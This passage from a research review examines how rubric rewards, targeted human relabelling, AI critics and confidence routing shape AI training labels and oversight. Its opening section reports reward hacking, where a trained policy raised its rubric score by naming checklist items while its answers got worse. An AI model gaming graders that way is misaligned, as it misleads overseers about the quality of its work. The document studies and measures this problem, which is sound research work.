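Appropriateness also fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but it rose by 16.0 in writing, where two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy.

### Changing how the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. In a test before training, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy can therefore gain more reward from easy additions than from getting the main decision right.

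The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, the hospital and medicine criteria could form one group with a weight of 7. An answer that meets both still gets 0.7. An answer that omits the hospital but meets the other two criteria drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

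| Medical training reward | Appropriateness | Score on individual criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone wasn't the problem. The single overall rating did as well as ProRubric and needed no regrouping. It resembles the implicit version that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, so that version may have been less prone to this kind of hacking than their weighted sum.

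No version of the reward restored appropriateness to its starting level. SFT on example answers from the same dataset raised it to 66.3 and scored slightly higher than ProRubric on HealthBench (35.1 against 34.7). SFT therefore beat reinforcement learning on both measures, the opposite of what Gunjal and colleagues found. However, the two studies used different example answers, and SFT reduced accuracy on two multiple-choice tests.

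### Revising the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can also become outdated, because the policy may find a new way to score well that the criteria don't penalize. Meta dealt with outdated reward models by collecting new human comparisons, and *CARE* (2026) argues that the equivalent remedy for rubrics is to update them during training.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) starts from human-written rubrics. During training, o3-mini compares pairs of answers and adds new criteria based on their differences. Policies trained this way scored higher than policies trained on the human-written rubrics alone, even though the test used none of the added criteria. But the test still measured rubric scores, which rose in the medical experiments while the answers got worse.

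Other methods change the rubric in different ways:

- *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, bases its first rubrics on search results, because a model writing from memory may not know what a good report should contain. It then revises them as the policy changes.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to rewrite criteria and change their weights, while preserving the original requirements.
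- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the policy never trains on quite the same target twice. This makes any one loophole less profitable, but can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote.
- *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concentrates on telling very good answers apart, because errors among the highest-scoring answers do the most damage.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gets its human input from passages by skilled writers, who don't have to write criteria or grade anything. It addresses a problem with AI judges, which often rated machine-written text above expert human writing. The researchers have the current policy continue the openings of the human passages, then train a model to write rubrics that score the human versions higher. They train the policy on those rubrics and repeat the process with its new output. The cycle ends when the rubrics can no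 longer distinguish the policy's writing from the experts'. This could mean that the policy now writes as well as the experts, or only that the rubric writer can't describe the remaining difference.

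## RLTHF: sending people the labels an AI probably got wrong

Experts who write a rubric do their work before the AI judge starts. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proposed bringing people in after the judge has labelled every preference pair, to correct the labels that are probably wrong. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, had in mind companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model for them. These companies may not let the provider read all their data, which makes it hard to improve the judge's prompt on difficult cases.

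To find the wrong labels, RLTHF trains a reward model on the AI judge's labels and looks for labels that conflict with that model's scores. It doesn't rely on how confident the judge is.

### Ranking the labels

For every pair, RLTHF calculates how strongly the reward model agrees with the judge:

Δ = r(answer the judge preferred) − r(answer the judge rejected)

Suppose the judge has compared many answers about officeholders and usually preferred the one naming the current officeholder, but for South Africa it chose Jacob Zuma. The reward model learns the usual pattern, so it gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer −0.3, even though this pair was in its training data. Δ is therefore −1.5, and by the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model gives the judge's label a probability of 18%.

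A low Δ can also mean that the reward model gives the answers similar scores. That is a reason to ask a person, but it doesn't suggest that the judge was wrong.

RLTHF then sorts the pairs from the highest Δ to the lowest. Plotted in that order, Δ drops steeply, levels off and drops steeply again. Three points divide the curve:

- The elbow is where the first drop levels off. Labels to its left are the most reliable.
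- The knee is where the second drop begins. Labels to its right are the least reliable.
- The reflection point is where Δ is as far below zero as it is above zero at the elbow.

If the elbow is at 2 and the knee at 0, the reflection point is at −2, and RLTHF treats four example pairs as follows.

| Δ | Probability the reward model gives the judge's label | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95% | Trust the label |
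| 1.0 | 73% | Use it or leave it out, depending on a setting |
| −1.5 | 18% | Send it to a person, if the budget allows |
| −2.5 | 8% | Flip it without review |

People start at the reflection point because labels beyond it are so likely to be wrong that checking them would waste time. The elbow and knee are rough boundaries that the method estimates from the slope of the curve.

This ranking finds occasional errors better than consistent ones. The judge from the introduction, whose errors all favoured the longer answer, chose it in 700 of 1,000 pairs. If the reward model measured only length, it would score longer answers 0.85 higher. The judge's 200 wrong labels would have a Δ of +0.85 and look correct. Its 300 correct labels for shorter answers would have a Δ of −0.85 and look suspicious, so people would spend their time confirming correct labels.

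RLTHF has one safeguard against this. Before the first round of corrections, people check a sample from the top of the ranking (under 0.1% of the data). If they often disagree with the judge, the developers rewrite its instructions. Xu and colleagues never had to rewrite them in their experiments.

### Training the next reward model

The next reward model trains on the human labels and the judge's more reliable ones. Two settings control the mixture.

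The back-off ratio sets how far left of the knee the trusted pairs end. A high ratio gives cleaner labels but leaves out more pairs in the middle. Xu and colleagues set it at 60% for the first three rounds, then lowered it to 40%, 20% and 10%, since later rankings contain fewer errors.

The amplification ratio is the number of times each human-labelled pair appears in the training data, normally four. Without repetition, the human labels would have little influence because the judge's labels far outnumber them. For example, 1,610 human labels next to 20,000 trusted AI labels make up 7% of the training data, but four copies of each make up 24%. In the tests, four copies worked better than one or eight. Repetition helped most in early rounds, when there were few human labels, and later increased the risk of overfitting to them.

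The new reward model then ranks all the pairs again, which brings up different labels for people to check.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets. HH-RLHF contains about 161,000 of the comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic collected before Constitutional AI. TL;DR contains 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the last reward model to label the whole dataset.

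RLTHF uses a quarter of HH-RLHF, or about 40,250 pairs. Each round uses human labels for 4% of these (1,610 pairs), which is 1% of the full dataset. Six rounds need about 9,700 labels, which is 6% of HH-RLHF but 24% of the quarter used. Seven rounds on TL;DR need about 6,500. For the same number of human labels, using half or a quarter of the data worked better than using all of it, but an eighth seemed to have too little variety.

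### Simulated annotators

Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for these experiments. When the method called for a human label, they used the one already in the dataset. Before the experiments, they had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label that didn't match its predictions, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the flipped labels as the correct answers in all the experiments.

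The appendix explains why. Both datasets contain many annotation mistakes, which end up in the same part of the ranking as the difficult pairs. RLTHF would pick out these mistakes and pass them on to later rounds. Xu and colleagues thought this would penalize the method unfairly, since the mistakes came partly from annotators' heavy workload, which RLTHF is meant to reduce.

The flipping makes the test much easier, though, because every "human" label then agrees with the reward model that did the flipping. RLTHF's reward models therefore had to learn to match another reward model, probably built on the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A reward model's labels are more regular than people's, which favours a method that uses reward models to select and correct labels.

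Real annotators disagree much more. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data, reports that two annotators usually agreed on 60% to 75% of pairs in earlier studies, although its own annotators agreed on almost 80%. If two equally good annotators agree on 75% of pairs and make their mistakes independently, each is right about 85% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would then match only about 85% of their labels, whereas RLTHF's reward models matched around 90% of the flipped labels.

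The 6% figure also leaves out human work. The reward model that corrected the labels had learned from all 161,000 human comparisons, so the whole dataset helped correct each of the 9,700 labels. A company starting with unlabelled data would have no such model. If its annotators made mistakes as often as the flipping implies, about 2,400 of their 9,700 labels would be wrong, and RLTHF would repeat each of those four times. They would probably make more mistakes than that, because RLTHF gives people the difficult pairs. Having three people label each pair would remove some of the errors, but raise the total to about 29,000 labels, or 18% of the dataset.

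Averaging also works only if the errors are random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was skewed in a particular direction. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### What the corrected labels added

GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate on HH-RLHF, measured against the flipped labels. With human labels for 6% of the dataset, RLTHF's reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on test pairs. On TL;DR, the corresponding figures were 78.8% and 88.0%, with human labels for 7% of the dataset. GPT-4o mini's labels were less accurate than GPT-4o's, by 2.6 percentage points on HH-RLHF and 5.6 on TL;DR. But with 10% human labels, the reward models that started from them were within half a point of those that started from GPT-4o's on both datasets.

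Xu and colleagues also replaced the same number of GPT-4o's labels, chosen at random, with human labels. RLTHF's gain per human label was 15.9 times as large on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR, so human labels on randomly chosen pairs must have added only about one point on HH-RLHF. A small gain is expected, because if GPT-4o mislabels a quarter of the pairs, three out of four randomly checked labels need no correction. At that rate, 9,700 checks fix about 2,450 of some 41,000 errors.

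The comparison exaggerates the value of choosing the right pairs. The random baseline, which Xu and colleagues call a "strawman", apparently had neither repeated human labels nor back-off. Another of their experiments shows how much those two techniques matter. It started from GPT-4o mini's labels and added human labels for 1% of the dataset per round.

| Reward model accuracy | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
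|---|---|---|
| Before any corrections | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Five rounds, no human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Five rounds, human labels without repetition or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Five rounds, full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without human labels, repeated retraining reinforced the reward model's existing predictions and barely improved it. But even carefully chosen human labels added almost nothing until the researchers repeated them in the training data and removed the doubtful AI labels. A fair test of the selection method would compare these labels with randomly chosen human labels, using the same repetition and filtering.

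It would also help to know how well about 9,700 human labels work on their own. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4's reward model on a human-rated dataset of about that size, without AI labels. Xu and colleagues compared RLTHF with AI labels alone, AI labels mixed with human labels for randomly chosen examples, and human labels for the whole dataset, but not with a small set of human labels alone.

### One round or several

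RLTHF compares labels collected in several rounds with the same number collected at once, which Meta's reports did not do. By the fourth round, the reward model was up to 4.2 points more accurate than after a single large batch. The first corrections improve the ranking, so later human labels go to pairs where they are more useful.

Smaller batches brought no clear further benefit. Xu and colleagues recommend splitting the budget into about two batches, because every round requires training another reward model and waiting for annotators.

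This result supports only part of the case for collecting feedback in rounds. Meta collected new comparisons because the policy had begun to write different kinds of answers. RLTHF uses the same answers throughout and changes only which labels people check.

### From labels to policies

Xu and colleagues also used DPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-3B, on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each resulting policy's answers with those of the same model after SFT. They chose Claude as the judge because GPT-4 might favour policies trained on labels from its own family of models.

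| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as originally given | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF beat GPT-4o's labels by 8.9 points on HH-RLHF and by 3.1 on TL;DR, where GPT-4o's labels were already nearly as good as the human ones. It also beat the flipped human labels by just over 2 points on both datasets. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, so the 2-point lead is probably not just luck in the choice of prompts, but it could still depend on the particular training runs.

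Xu and colleagues attribute the lead to noise in the human labels, which RLTHF's back-off had kept out of the reward model's training data. But in this comparison, a reward model had already cleaned the human labels. Both policies therefore learned from a reward model's judgments, and the result shows which reward model produced the policy that Claude rated higher. It doesn't show that 9,700 fresh human labels would beat 161,000.

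The last row supports flipping labels, since the flipped labels produced better policies than the originals on both datasets. But here too an AI judge, rather than people, compared the finished policies, and it may recognise a reward model's consistent preferences more easily than those of many different people.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that some policies won more than 90% of comparisons according to a weak reward model, while their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by over 10 percentage points. The RLTHF experiments measured only preference accuracy and win rates, which would not reveal such a loss.

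### Flipping labels without review

RLTHF flips the most strongly contradicted labels without human review. This saves people time, but flipping a correct label creates a new error. If 60 of 100 suspicious labels are wrong, flipping all 100 corrects those 60 but makes the other 40 wrong. Removing all 100 pairs would eliminate the 60 errors without adding new ones, but would leave 100 fewer pairs for training.

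In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared flipping with removal on four preference datasets. They trained eight reward models on each dataset, averaged the score gaps and treated the pairs with the smallest gaps as mislabelled. They then trained Llama3-8B by DPO on the cleaned data and had GPT-4o compare it with the same model trained on the original data.

| Share of wins and ties | Suspicious pairs removed | Suspicious labels flipped |
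|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons (HH) | 68.0% | 52.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.5% | 64.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.5% | 46.5% |

Removing pairs worked much better than flipping their labels on two datasets and about equally well on the others. On Anthropic's comparisons, flipping also lowered the average score given by a separate reward model from 6.0 to 5.2, which seems to contradict the improvement Xu and colleagues saw after flipping. One difference is that Xu and colleagues flipped only labels that their reward model contradicted, while Yeh and Li flipped a fixed share of the pairs, including any with small gaps that still favoured the original label.

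How well the reward model detects mistakes probably matters more than whether they are flipped or removed. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI gained far more from flipped pairs when human labels had guided the curation than when AI had done it alone. RLTHF's first flips are closer to the AI-only case, because its first reward model was trained only on AI labels. A more cautious option is to keep the labels and change the training loss to allow for some of them being reversed, as *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, does for DPO.

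### Other ways to choose pairs

RLTHF needs an AI label for every pair before it can look for mistakes. Most other methods choose pairs that have no label yet, which is called active learning. Liu and colleagues list several criteria in their statistical survey of RLHF, such as choosing pairs where the reward model's estimate of the score gap is most uncertain. Some methods also choose annotators by expertise.

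Researchers disagree about what size of gap is most useful. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) favours moderate gaps and a varied selection of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one answer wins. That product is 0.25 when the answers are evenly matched but 0.09 when p is 0.9, so a label on an obvious case teaches the reward model little. A label on two nearly identical answers also teaches it little, because it can't learn which feature made the difference.

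*ActiveUltraFeedback* instead introduces two methods that look for pairs of answers with large predicted gaps in quality, because such pairs should give a clear signal for fine-tuning. It reports results as good as or better than those of fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. The two recommendations may suit different purposes, since answers of similar quality help a reward model find the boundary between better and worse, while a policy may learn more from a clearly good answer paired with a clearly bad one. *Targeting Misalignment* (2026) is closer to RLTHF. It sends "high-conflict" question-answer pairs for additional feedback and uses the result to refine both the reward model and the policy.

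Careful selection doesn't always help. Oh and colleagues compared random and actively selected pairs of answers that policies wrote during DPO training. Their active method chose the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by DPO. It gave no consistent advantage in win rate and took about 20 times as long per round. It did prevent some collapses in Gemma-2B, a fragile model whose benchmark scores fell by about 10 points on average with two of the judges when pairs were chosen at random.

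Oh and colleagues suggest that a policy's own fresh answers are already informative enough for a random sample to work well. They tested one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with labels from other models. Their result also applies more to active learning than to RLTHF, where every pair already has an AI label. Checking a correct label changes nothing in the data, so there is more to gain from finding the wrong ones.

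### The missing test with live annotators

Skywork's project comes closest to testing this approach with real people, because the researchers used the reward model's mistakes to choose which pairs to add next. However, the AI-only and human-guided curation in its long comparison both used the pairs found this way, so it shows what human guidance added but not whether choosing pairs by the reward model's mistakes was better than choosing them at random.

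To test RLTHF directly, researchers would start with unlabelled pairs and pay annotators to judge two sets of them, one selected by the method and one drawn at random. They would apply the same repetition and back-off to both sets. They would record how long each label took as well as the number of labels, because 9,700 difficult comparisons could take much longer than 9,700 ordinary ones. People who had not supplied the training labels would then compare the finished policies.

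## Fact-checking and safety ratings: passing an AI judge's uncertain cases to people

RLTHF trains a separate reward model to find the labels that an AI judge probably got wrong. A simpler approach, called confidence-based routing, keeps the judge's labels for cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to people. Google DeepMind tested it on fact-checking in 2025, and a larger group of researchers tested it on a range of safety ratings in 2026. Both studies hired live raters, unlike the RLTHF experiments. Routing clearly helped with fact-checking but did very little for the safety ratings.

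Passing uncertain cases to people improves the labels only if people judge those cases better than the AI does. Developers can try to improve people's judgments by showing them some of the AI's work, as OpenAI had already done with people who check code.

### CriticGPT: AI critiques for people who check code

People often overlook bugs in model-written code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out such bugs. In one example, a user wanted a Python function that opened only files inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT commented that this was insecure, because a folder with a similar name (say "/safedir-old") would also pass the check.

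To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the same code. Knowing about at least one real bug made it easier for them to tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good. A reward model learned from the rankings, and CriticGPT was trained with PPO to get high scores from that model.

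Contractors from the same pool then reviewed code with and without CriticGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Those using CriticGPT started from a form prefilled with its comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted some, and less often added their own.

People using CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), they outperformed people without help 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. People mostly helped by removing bad comments, so the joint reviews had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though still more than people produced alone.

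McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because people reviewed only the answers it had flagged, and some may have accepted an incorrect critique.

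OpenAI announced that it was starting to add such critics to its RLHF labelling. Nobody had yet trained a policy on labels made with a critic's help, and McAleese and colleagues considered doing so too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that a critic could also introduce its own consistent biases.

### Confidence from 50 samples

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked whether people and an AI rater could do better together than either could alone. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. For each sentence, three trained fact-checkers judged whether it was accurate, and the majority verdict became the gold label.

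The AI rater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes as evidence, assessed each claim and then rated the whole sentence as accurate or inaccurate. One typical sentence, from an answer about green lakes, stated that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae.

The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 per sentence on average. They used the majority verdict as the AI's rating and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the confidence. If 20 of 33 outputs rate the sentence about algae as accurate, the confidence is 20/33, or 0.61. The confidence can't fall below 0.5 because there are only two possible verdicts.

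The method used people's ratings for sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's ratings for the rest. To measure the effect of different thresholds, the researchers had people rate all 1,918 sentences. They hired 475 people through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants, and didn't select them for skill in fact-checking. The raters could search the web, and each sentence received five or six ratings on average.

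| Sentences | Number | AI rater | People, by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The approximate figures in the middle row are calculated from the other two rows. People were less accurate than the AI rater overall, and much less accurate on the sentences where its confidence was high. But of the 280 uncertain sentences, people got about 200 right and the AI rater about 169. Using people's answers for those sentences adds about 30 correct labels out of 1,918, which raises overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%.

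The uncertain sentences made up 15% of the set but contained about 111 of the AI rater's 236 errors, or 47%. The AI made the other 125 or so errors with a confidence above 0.62, so they stayed in the data and made up most of the roughly 205 errors that remained after routing.

These 280 sentences needed roughly 1,540 human ratings. At the average speed of 25 ratings an hour, that is about 61 hours of work, or two hours for each additional correct label. Having people rate everything would have taken about 420 hours and made the labels worse.

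Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the 1.6-point figure is slightly optimistic. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI rater, so the result doesn't depend on picking exactly 0.62. An appendix gives the accuracy of the same majority vote on all sentences as 84.7%, not 80.6%, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

### Evidence helps, verdicts mislead

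Jain and colleagues tested whether seeing some of the AI rater's work would make people even more accurate on the 280 uncertain sentences. It was far from obvious that it would, because the AI was less accurate than people on those sentences. The researchers divided raters into ten separate groups. One group worked without help, and the others saw various combinations of the AI's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence.

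Only one combination, search results with quoted evidence, significantly improved the accuracy of individual raters.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

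The 45% figure follows from the others in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but much worse than people without any help when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit.

The harm from over-reliance depends on which cases people receive. The AI rater was wrong on 40% of the uncertain sentences but only 12% of all sentences. A display that raises people's accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong could therefore look useful in a test on the whole dataset but be nearly useless when people receive only the uncertain cases. Developers need to test an assistant on the cases people will rate.

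Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw only its verdict and confidence, even though the confidence displayed for these sentences was never much above 60% and the interface warned that the verdict could be wrong. In a further test, the researchers offered raters double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Unassisted raters became more accurate on sentences the AI got wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on it.

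Quotes avoid the problem because they leave the conclusion to the rater. They are also useful when the AI finds the right web page but misreads it. Search results without selected quotes made no significant difference. Neither did a "debate" that showed raters one fact-check arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. The debate roughly doubled the amount of text, and many raters may have ignored it. All forms of assistance made raters slower.

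### The benefit faded with practice

Jain and colleagues ran the evidence condition again with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, compared with 71.3% for unassisted people in the first round. Combining these votes with the AI's confident ratings brought total accuracy to 91.3%, the best result in the study.

The evidence doesn't account for the whole increase from 89.3%, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again and had become better at the task. In a later round, individual raters without assistance were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the evidence, so the assistant added almost nothing.

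Showing practised raters the AI's full assistance, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%, compared with 74.1% without assistance. A developer who employs the same annotators for months may gain more from training them than from giving them an assistant. An assistant that helped in a pilot may later make annotators less accurate.

Even with practice, people were less accurate than the AI rater on the full set. Their majority vote was right 85.8% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI, so the combination still depended on passing the AI's uncertain cases to people.

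### Safety ratings: less gain from routing

Rishub Jain, joint first author on the DeepMind study, then led two projects that tried routing on other kinds of ratings. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions about facts, science, long texts and deception. Routing between people and GPT-5-mini raised accuracy on the test questions only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On a separate selection of questions the model was least sure about, people without help were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, raters had beaten the AI on its uncertain cases.

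The larger project, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items, with three people rating each item in each of three conditions. In the unassisted condition, a vote among the three was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also used Gemini 3 Flash, which was slightly less accurate than Sonnet.

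The items come from eight datasets and cover very different kinds of rating. The scores below are for six of the datasets and include only items that the researchers did not use to fit their routers.

| What raters decide | People | Sonnet | Best routing policy | Perfect choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions that need a search | 80.4% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
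| Which statements about a culture are true | 71.0% | 72.8% | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| Whether a household robot should carry out a task | 84.7% | 78.3% | 79.3% | 88.3% |
| Whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive | 46.9% | 46.6% | 48.0% | 61.5% |
| Which of two replies the original user preferred | 46.1% | 53.4% | 53.2% | 70.4% |
| When law or medicine treats groups differently | 37.9% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 91.4% |

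Shi and colleagues aimed to choose datasets on which a model scored below 70% accuracy during screening, so that people would have errors to correct. The average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well current models label ordinary training data.

### Opportunity, risk and the oracle router

People and Sonnet were right about equally often, but not on the same items.

| Share of all 3,957 items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
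|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% of items on which only people were right the opportunity, because sending these to people corrects an error. The 15.5% on which only Sonnet was right is the risk, because sending these to people replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Choosing between the two sources makes no difference to accuracy on the remaining items. The accuracy of a combined system is therefore:

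accuracy = AI's accuracy + opportunity captured − risk incurred

Suppose a router sends people half of the opportunity cases and half of the risk cases. Accuracy becomes 65.3 + 6.35 − 7.75 = 63.9%, which is lower than Sonnet's own 65.3%. To improve accuracy, the router has to pick out the items on which people are right.

An oracle router would always choose the correct answer if either source had it. It would capture the whole opportunity and incur no risk, reaching 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. This is an upper limit that no real router can reach, because reaching it requires knowing the correct answers in advance.

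That limit is probably too high, because it includes lucky guesses. If two judges each flip a coin on yes-or-no questions, each is right 50% of the time, and at least one is right 75% of the time. The oracle router would score 75%, but a real router couldn't beat 50%. The ratings of paired replies look similar, with people and Sonnet right about half the time and the oracle scoring 70.4%. This dataset is also the closest of the eight to the preference pairs used in fine-tuning. The raters hadn't seen the earlier conversation, which made it harder to guess what the original user preferred.

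In practice, routing achieved very little of the possible gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a measure of confidence, a way of rescaling it, and a pair of human and AI answers. For each configuration, they took the routing policy that had worked best on the test items. Although this choice favored routing, the results averaged 0.3 points below those from using only the human or only the AI answers, whichever was better.

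The better single source is a demanding baseline, because sometimes it is the people and sometimes the AI, and a developer may not know in advance which it will be. Always using Sonnet gave 67.0% accuracy across all the test items, and the best policy for passing cases to unassisted people raised this to 68.0%. This gain was small but statistically significant, while the oracle router would have reached 79.1%.

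### Calibration and discrimination

A router needs a confidence score that separates the judge's right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration, the usual test of such scores, measures only whether the stated confidence matches the judge's actual accuracy. An AI judge that is right on 65% of items and reports 65% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use that score to choose which items to send to people.

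Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A judge that gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but its AUROC is 1, and a threshold between the two numbers would find every error.

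Shi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. The AUROC for people was 0.64, with agreement among the three raters used as their confidence. An AUROC of 0.73 means that if we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one has the higher confidence roughly a quarter of the time.

Rescaling the confidence scores improved calibration over all the datasets together, but better calibration doesn't necessarily improve discrimination. For example, a formula that turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.8 into 0.65 leaves the answers in the same order. Calibration over the whole collection also didn't guarantee calibration for any one kind of rating, since the rescaled confidence was still off by 14 to 18 percentage points on average within single datasets.

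Repeated sampling can't reveal an error that the AI makes every time. On unsafe tasks for the household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five on 39 items that people got right, so the router treated Sonnet as certain and kept its answers. The same thing happened on 18 items with Gemini. DeepMind's router had the same weakness, with its 125 or so confident errors.

Even when an AI judge's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones well, passing uncertain cases to people helps only if people do better on them. A question that makes the judge uncertain may be hard for people too. When at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people were right in more of their disagreements with Sonnet about cultural statements (33 against 17), but Sonnet was right in more of those about reasoning puzzles (17 against 11).

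Some routers learned to send almost every item to the AI. When paired with Gemini, a router that estimated the accuracy of both people and the AI always chose the AI, and one with a fitted threshold chose it on 98% of items. This prevented losses but produced no real gain.

Shi and colleagues then tried routing questions by content, giving a language model a list of topics on which people had done well in the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues. This routing improved the ratings of deception but worsened those about cultures, and on average it did no better than the AI alone. People's strengths in one set of tasks apparently don't predict their strengths in another.

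### Why fact-checking gained more

The kind of task explains part of the difference. A person who isn't sure whether phosphorus feeds algae can look it up, and the search is no harder when the AI rater is unsure about the sentence. Someone reading a message for signs of deception can't look up the answer in the same way. In the study by Shi and colleagues, routing between people and Sonnet worked best on factual questions, where it gained 5 points. With Gemini, which was right 89.2% of the time on its own, routing gained only 0.4 points on the same questions.

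Router design also matters. Jain and colleagues chose one threshold for one task. Shi and colleagues fitted each policy to pooled items from several datasets, then applied it to those datasets and to two others that were not used for fitting. A shared threshold works badly when people are better than the AI at one task and far worse at another. For the household robot, sending every item to people would have given 84.7%, while the best policy for combining unassisted people with Sonnet gave only 79.3%. A developer with a small gold set for each task could check whether people or the AI do better on it before routing individual items by confidence.

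DeepMind also collected more human votes for each answer, five or six compared with three. Extra votes reduce noise, which makes people more useful on the cases passed to them. DeepMind's confidence scores were also finer because they came from about 33 samples. Shi and colleagues measured agreement across five samples, which allows only a few possible values.

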